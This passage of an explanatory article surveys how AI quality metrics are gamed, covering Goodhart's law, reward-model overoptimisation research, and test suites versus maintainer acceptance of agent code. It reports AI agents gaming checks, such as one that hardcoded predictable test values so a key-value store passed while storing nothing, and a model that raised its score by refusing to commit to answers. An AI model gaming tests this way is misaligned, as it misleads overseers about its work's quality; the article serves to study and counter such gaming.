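# How AI quality metrics get gamed, and cheap measures of output quality that resist it

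## Quality metrics, proxies and what optimisation does to them

An AI quality metric is a number that stands for how good an AI system's output is. Developers compute these metrics for the work of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a software fault or researching a question and writing a report. The metrics come from automatic tests, other AI models that grade the work, and records of what users do with it. Companies use them to help decide which model to release and which behaviour to train into the next one. But a score can rise while the work stays the same or gets worse, and optimising harder for the score tends to widen the gap between the score and the quality of the work.

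Target quality is what the user wants from an output. A proxy is a measurable signal that developers use in place of target quality. They check the proxy against a gold measure, which is the most trusted measure they can get, such as an expert's review. Gaming means raising the proxy score without raising target quality, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Why developers score a stand-in

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The company wants a change that charges customers correctly, breaks nothing else and leaves code that the next engineer can follow. To check this, an experienced engineer must read the change closely, and some problems appear only months later, when somebody tries to build on the code or a customer complains. The company also has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the software and compare the results with expected ones.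 It runs within minutes and costs almost nothing, so the company uses the share of tests passed as a proxy for the quality of the change.

A measure of agent output can be "cheap" because it saves money, expert time or waiting. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists the cost of collecting data separately from the data's availability and from immediacy, meaning how quickly the metric gives feedback. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that expert review is expensive and can drift unless someone keeps the grading standard steady. Outcomes after release avoid some of that trouble, but they arrive slowly and exist only for the changes that the company let through. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026), Amazon told its software engineers in an October 2026 memo that it had in some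 cases relied on how much AI they used and how many code changes they made, because long-term outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to isolate.

Using a proxy can be sensible. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, compares the loss from using a proxy with the resources needed to measure true value directly. If V is the best achievable true value and P is the true value at the point where the proxy is highest, the loss from maximising the proxy is V − P. Measuring true value is worthwhile whenever the resources it takes are worth no more than that loss. In practice, a developer rarely knows the loss without doing at least some of the better measurement.

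### Where the pressure comes from

A proxy does little damage if nobody acts on it. Optimisation pressure is how hard training, selection or tuning pushes outputs towards a higher proxy score.

The most direct way to optimise a metric is reinforcement learning, which trains a model so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. In best-of-n selection, the developer generates n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. In prompt search, the developer tries many wordings of the agent's instructions and keeps whichever scores best. Companies also run A/B tests on the software around a model, giving two groups of users different versions of its tools or interface and keeping the version with the better usage figures. Staff may also optimise a metric if their employer ranks or pays them on it.

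Some optimisation pressure is easy to overlook. Jarmak counts any process in which a verdict affects which behaviour survives, whatever the team calls it. For example, if a monitor flags suspicious runs and a script reruns the agent until no flag appears, that is best-of-n selection against the monitor, even though the agent never sees the monitor's verdict. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) therefore describes a system by its evaluator and by how aggressively the system searches against it, so two systems with the same evaluator can have different gaps between score and quality.

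At Amazon, people gamed the metric. An internal leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. Fortune (2026) reported in May that some employees were running AI on trivial tasks to inflate their counts of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reported that Amazon had then abolished the ranking. Both reports rely on unnamed insiders who spoke to the Financial Times, but a senior vice-president's message asking staff not to use AI for its own sake is consistent with them. Amazon said that the dashboard had never been a formal or approved tool, which would mean that even an unofficial ranking gave employees enough incentive to game it.

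### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to a paper he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, on Britain's experience of managing its money supply. According to the law, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalled, in remarks reproduced on the web page *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. He also described the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

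The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell had noticed much the same thing about social statistics, apparently before Goodhart did.

Stated as a slogan, Goodhart's law does not distinguish between failures with different causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

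The regressional mechanism requires only an imperfect score. Picking the highest-scoring output selects for errors that raised the score as well as for quality. If an AI judge (a language model that grades outputs) scores a hundred reports, the top-scoring report is probably good, but the judge probably overrated it.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let score = quality + error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.71, which is respectable. Now take an output that scores 4. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the total, and the expected quality is 2. The general rule for normal distributions with mean 0 is

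expected quality = score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same score of 4 implies an expected quality of only 0.8.

Best-of-n selection shows the effect of increasing optimisation pressure. With the original numbers, the best of 10 outputs has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The overstatement roughly doubles, from about 1.1 to about 2.3, but quality also rises. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable for any inexact metric. In this simple model it is also fairly benign. The score overstates quality, but selecting on it doesn't make the output worse, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

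One candidate is the extremal mechanism, in which a relationship that holds across ordinary outputs fails for extreme ones. This can happen because the developer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary data, or because things work differently past some boundary. For example, among reports of two to six pages, the longer ones may well be more thorough, but an agent pushed to write longer reports could produce sixty pages in which readers can't find the answer.

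In the causal mechanism, score and quality are correlated for a reason that changing the score does not affect. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings. Similarly, a developer might notice that careful programmers write more explanatory comments and tell an agent to comment more. The agent would then add comments without writing the code any more carefully.

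The adversarial mechanism involves another party with goals of its own. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, an agent whose training rewards passing tests may write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Kirorank is another example. An incentive that does not quite match the goal is enough to produce the cobra effect, even without malice. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* draws a similar lesson from earlier research, attributing the gap between the proxy and the goal to the proxy itself rather than to the optimiser's intent.

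The mechanisms often occur together, and a shortage of resources can make any of them worse. Neth builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. In one example, true value is the sum of two features, x and y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Neth calls the features happiness and beauty, but x could equally be the behaviour that a test suite checks and y the readability of the code. Suppose both start at 3, for a true value of 6. A developer who maximises x alone can at first raise it to about 3.58 without changing y, which brings true value to nearly 6.6. After that, x can rise only if y falls. When y reaches zero, x and true value are both about 4.25.

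Neth calls a proxy of this kind "locally valid" because it is a good guide near the starting point and a bad one further out. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) gives a hypothetical software example, in which an agent lowers a code-complexity score by splitting functions into too many pieces, making the program harder to read. Researchers have also measured the rise and fall with reward models, which learn to predict which output people prefer.

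The argument has limits. If x and y both start at 2, the same process raises true value from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy still beats doing nothing. The general result also describes only where optimisation ends up in the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the decline begins, which is what a developer would most like to know.

### Inaccurate from the start, or damaged by use

Some proxies are inaccurate even before anyone optimises against them. Jarmak cites a study of panels in which several AI models vote on the best answer. In the worst case, the panel's accuracy was 32.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the panel had picked a correct answer whenever one was among the candidates. The vote was a poor way of choosing even though nothing had been trained to fool it.

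Jarmak's own benchmark for coding agents had a different problem. For one day, its scoring rewarded recall, the share of the relevant material that an agent returned. Recall is a reasonable measure when agents return a handful of files, but an agent could earn a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository. Jarmak withdrew the reward the next day and made the default a score that also penalises irrelevant material. The new score still leaves other strategies open, such as retrieving less or compressing the text aggressively.

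The two faults need different checks and different repairs. A single comparison with a gold measure can expose initial inaccuracy, and better reference labels may fix it. Detecting damage from optimisation requires repeating the comparison after optimisation, with the same kind of tasks and the same grading procedure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes the false-pass rate, which reflects how often an AI judge passes failed work, as a direct measurement of how far a metric has drifted towards rewarding form over outcome. A high rate shows that the judge is too lenient, but without an earlier reading it cannot show drift, because the judge may always have been that lenient.

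Developers also cannot expect to find a metric that no optimiser could exploit. Jarmak reports a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about an idealised agent that can adopt any policy, including randomised ones. In their linear setting, improving one reward function is guaranteed never to lower another only if at least one of them is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same value. Real agents have fewer options and limited time to search, so a proxy may hold up well in practice. Its validity then depends on those limits, and it needs checking again when a stronger model or a larger pool of candidates loosens them.

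### Two questions to ask of any measure

Researchers validate most proxies by collecting ordinary outputs that nobody has manipulated, asking people to rate them and calculating how closely the proxy's scores follow the ratings. This evidence is necessary but not sufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between proxy and target across some set of observed cases does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy score also has the highest target value. The proxy also needs validation under the pressures it will face in use. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance.

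A separate question is whether the measure resists gaming. Researchers test this by changing an output without improving it, for instance by padding it or making it sound more confident, and checking whether the score goes up. Manheim lists "non-corruptibility" as a requirement separate from cost and speed. A measure can track quality and still be easy to game. Amazon's memo called its usage metrics "deeply flawed" but, Human Resources Director reported, still maintained that they had correlated well with the results that matter. That may be true, though the report gives no figures, and Kirorank had already shown how easily staff could inflate that kind of count. Conversely, a score that gives every output five out of ten can't be gamed, but it is useless for telling good work from bad.

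Evidence that a measure resists gaming also varies in strength. Formal trials usually apply a fixed list of tricks, and withstanding all of them is real evidence of resistance. But reinforcement learning can keep searching for whatever raises the score, including tricks the researchers never thought of, so the stronger test is to train or select agents to score well on the measure and have people judge their output.

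## Reward models: an experiment that measured the gap as pressure grew

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, then trains a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Measuring the effect on quality is expensive because people have to judge new outputs at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human judges.

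The three OpenAI researchers froze a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the gold measure. This gold model scored pairs of answers to written instructions and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as they went. A gold score of 0 is the starting model's average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

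One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the gold score recovered to 0.55. Single questions are noisy, and the pattern was much cleaner when averaged over many questions.

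### Distance from the starting model

To describe that pattern, the researchers needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If P(x) is the optimised model's probability of output x and Q(x) is the starting model's, then

KL = sum over all outputs of P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)).

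Identical models have a KL of zero. Suppose the starting model writes long answers half the time and short ones the other half, and training raises the share of long answers to 90%. The KL for length alone is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

For best-of-n, developers can estimate KL with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The formula assumes that samples almost never repeat. If a model had only ten equally likely answers, the true KL could never exceed log 10, about 2.3, however many samples the developer drew. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact value in small cases like this and proposes a different estimate. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so this assumption is less of a problem for them.

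### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of KL and found that two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here a governs the early gain and b how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/2b. The gold score there is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance where the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times d.

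With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5.

| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten samples capture almost three quarters of the available gain. Increasing the number from 1,400 to 60,000 takes about forty times as much computation and makes the answers slightly worse. With these numbers, though, it would take an impractically large number of samples for quality to fall back to its starting level.

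The researchers chose both formulas because they fitted the data. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because the researchers settled on it using data for up to 1,000 samples and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and also for the same damage, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another.

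### What moved the peak

Larger proxies resisted gaming better. The coefficients a and b changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the benefit came from a smaller b, while a hardly changed. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. The additional comparisons had to be new, since training on the same ones four times made no difference.

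The researchers also tried a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

RLHF commonly subtracts a KL penalty from the reward as a safeguard. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. Its only benefit was the same as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

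The main limit of the experiment is that the gold measure was a model. In the riddle, the answer that scored 0.55 was about a pothole, and the gold model ranked it above "A sponge". Human labels also contain errors, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. Those errors add to the gap in real RLHF, but the curves don't include them.

### Later tests of the curves

Human ratings support the early part of the curve. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used texts such as summaries and translations that several people had rated. It proved that, for light optimisation, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A√KL + B × KL, or Ad + Bd² in terms of d, which is the same form as the best-of-n curve.

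Their derivation also shows that the correlation between proxy and quality determines how steeply the curve starts, because A equals √2 × that correlation × the standard deviation of quality. B depends on how people rate the outputs with unusually high or low proxy scores, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B. But Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a KL of 0.10, and choosing the better of two samples already produces a KL of 0.19. When they trained a model, with another model as judge, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave.

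The fall also appears with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support either formula.

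Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy it was indistinguishable from growth in proportion to log M.

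Their theory gives an upper bound on the gain, roughly proportional to the square root of KL or of log M, whichever is smaller. A developer with more data can therefore optimise further, but the amount of optimisation should grow only with the logarithm of the data. The bound levels off but doesn't fall, so it cannot explain why quality declines. Aouad and colleagues also relied on a model for their labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new model.

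A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it performs in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with AI judges choosing between pairs of drafts. One 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before answering, and training raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2% of test pairs. The writer trained against this judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the point where it had fallen to 501, a writer trained against the untrained judge was rated 542.

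Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the test set but produced a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge also had different training. The gold model also answered without reasoning, which may have favored similar judges, and a small follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a more general explanation for such reversals. It attributes most of the damage to errors among the highest-scoring outputs, because optimisation concentrates on those outputs. A test set of ordinary outputs contains few such high-scoring ones.

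The decline can also begin almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a model learned to raise its score by refusing to commit to an answer. Between training steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while its proxy score rose and KL stayed below 0.01. Three checkpoints are too few to fit a curve, but enough to rule out a KL limit that is safe for every task.

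An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so selecting on the proxy does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point. Even under those conditions, quality may decline throughout, or fall first and rise later.

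Retraining the reward model during optimisation can delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the gold score if a and b stayed the same. They expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

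### When a proxy cannot be gamed

The theorem that Jarmak reports, on why almost no proxy is safe from every optimiser, uses a strict definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). A proxy is "unhackable" if no change in the agent's behaviour can raise its expected proxy reward while lowering its expected true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but one that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable.

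Such proxies become much rarer when the agent can act at random. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and the worst policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. An agent can mix the two by tossing a weighted coin at the start. Now take a third policy that is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best policy by the true reward, but only as much as a 40% chance by the proxy. Switching from it to a 50% mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. To rule this out, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means that proxy and true reward rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that choose afresh at each step. The only unhackable proxies are those with the same ranking as the true reward and those that give every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.)

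The theorem assumes that the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously and that reward adds up over the situations it visits. Language models come close to meeting the first condition. But a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, even if training would never reach either of them.

The theorem also does not cover a developer choosing among, say, five finished models. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies vary in more than one direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to the original theorem. However, the proof starts from the true reward, which the developer does not have.

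*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised agent does worse than the agent the developer started with. In the table's best-of-n example, quality starts to fall after 1,400 samples, but this definition would not count it as hacking until about 200 billion.

### Rare but enormous errors

A small KL is meant to keep the model where the proxy is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

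Suppose a starting model produces an output that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The average proxy score goes up by about 1, yet KL is only about 0.006, and the other 999 outputs in every thousand are as good or bad as before. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, there are always larger ones to exploit, so the average score can rise without limit while KL shrinks towards zero and quality does not change. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely end up elsewhere. Capping the reward would remove the problem, but differences above the cap would then be ignored.

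Researchers scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models to look for heavy tails in the scores. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would score extremely high or low. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though no search can cover every possible text.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They describe a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling outputs. Selecting hard enough for a high score then picks middling outputs almost every time.

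### Qualities that the score leaves out

Like Neth's example of happiness and beauty, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) concerns a score that leaves out something that matters. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easily measured ones.

Their model assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. Let w be the value the user places on a dimension, r its weight in the score, and λ the degree to which the score, rather than the user's values, drives the agent. The agent then acts as if a scored dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unscored one had weight (1 − λ)w. The agent therefore puts less effort into the unscored dimensions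 than would be best for the user.

A coding agent might divide its effort between correct behaviour, which tests score, and readability, which they don't. If w is 1 for both, r is 1 for behaviour, λ is 0.5, and quality on each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on behaviour and 20% on readability. An even split would be best, but the loss is only about 5% of total value. If λ is 0.9, readability gets 1% of the effort and the loss is 23%. The theorem guarantees some loss but doesn't specify its size. It also compares the agent with an ideal one, so training could improve the agent on every dimension and still leave it short of the best split.

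Effort to improve one dimension of quality often improves others, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and clearer, and Wang and Huang accept that this weakens their result. Their argument about evaluators that give one overall score is less convincing. They argue that a single number controls only one direction of improvement and so loses nearly everything else. But their own measure of what the user wants is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions. A score that matched it would cause no distortion, so the distortion comes from dimensions that don't affect the score, however many numbers the evaluator reports.

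Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact and each interaction is another thing to check. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover up to 91% of the dimensions in the smaller system and at most 10% in the larger one. The harm from this drop in coverage depends on how much the unchecked interactions matter to users, which the count doesn't measure. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring whether its work gets worse on the dimensions that nobody scores.

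## Test suites: code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Test suites, like the one for the billing software, are the standard cheap proxy for the quality of an agent's code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, uses them to grade fixes for bugs reported in open-source projects. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before a human developer fixed the bug. Its code must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which check that the bug is gone. It must also pass tests that passed both before and after the human fix, which check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

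Tests are cheap enough to grade the many attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning, so they can serve as the reward. They also matter more as agents write more code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that agents on long tasks produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only real check. But a test covers only what its author thought to include.

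### A fast database that stored nothing

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a key-value store (a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name) about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but had stopped storing data.

The agent had found a predictable pattern in the test data. Suppose the benchmark saved "value-1" under key 1, "value-2" under key 2 and so on. A program could then answer a request for key 7 with "value-7" without having saved anything. This is much quicker than storing and retrieving data, and every answer matches the expected one, but the program could not return a phone number that a customer had saved.

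*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Stoica et al., 2026) describes two gaps that can remain when a program passes its tests. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Here, nobody had written that the program must keep whatever values users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. ("Model" here means a picture of the operating environment, not an AI model.) The benchmark used predictable values, unlike real users.

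Closing one gap may not close the other. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, because the program could not have computed them, but they would not have exposed a data store that keeps everything in temporary memory and loses it in a crash. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives surviving a crash as an example of a requirement that people easily leave out.

A single anecdote doesn't establish how often agents do this, but it shows that pressure to improve one score can lead to it when a second score fails to prevent it. The agent was trying to make the program faster, and the tests were meant to check that it still worked.

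### What maintainers rejected

Most code that passes its tests isn't a sham of this kind, but a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter its code, may still reject it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers whether they would accept such code and reported the results in March 2026.

Two of the maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by four Claude models and GPT-5. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for faulty tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for more work, and gave their main reason.

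The maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests. METR counted the rest as rejected, assuming that the tests rarely fail good code. A small check supported this assumption, with a wrongly failed change in only one of 27 issues.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their main code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

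On this adjusted scale, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the code, and some did not properly fix the reported fault even though they passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes did not properly fix the fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

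METR asked the maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable and recalculated the results, counting anything above 80% as a success. The models still scored roughly half as well as they did on the tests, so differences of taste over final details do not explain the gap.

The gap also changes how capable an agent appears. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers would accept the code. Both figures are rough because the tasks did not vary much in length.

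METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. It therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the code without their projects' usual automatic checks. They may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap, but METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the project's effect on its result can't be separated from the reviewer's.

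The study shows that tests are inaccurate, but not that optimisation made them so, because METR did not compare the same model before and after training on tests. The closest it comes to such evidence is the trend across models, where test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Acceptance is also measured early, and users may later rewrite or delete code they accepted.

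Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

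### A benchmark built around acceptance

Asking maintainers to review every output would be far too slow for routine use. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to record their judgement in advance in its FrontierCode benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. That comes to at least 6,000 hours for the original 150 tasks. Once the criteria exist, though, grading another solution takes little effort.

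Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including softer ones such as readability.

The grader uses ordinary tests where it can and adds other checks for what those tests miss. One check runs the tests the agent wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Another limits which files the agent may change and by how much. An AI judge assesses style and design.

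One task asked for a single function to send all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. An ordinary test would miss this because users would see the same text either way. But if a developer later redirected warnings to a file, only the first line of each would arrive there.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes the current version, which has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a fault everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On version 1.1 they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The new version also separates models better. The eight models Cognition compared were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1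 and spread over 28 points on version 2.0, where Kimi K3 came last with 17.7%.

These scores are not acceptance rates, so they aren't comparable to METR's figures. Cognition says that maintainers would approve any change that met the criteria, but it has not published a blind review like METR's to confirm this. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but their post is inconsistent about whether that figure covers only wrongly accepted solutions or also wrongly rejected ones.

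The person who wrote each FrontierCode task also tried to game it by submitting deliberately wrong or lazy solutions, with Devin suggesting further tricks, and tightened any criterion that let them through. The tasks are kept private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs flagged for looking up solutions online scored zero in that version. All this is evidence that FrontierCode resists known tricks, but nobody has yet reported training a model to score well on it and then asking maintainers whether the model's code had improved.

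### When the only way to pass is to cheat

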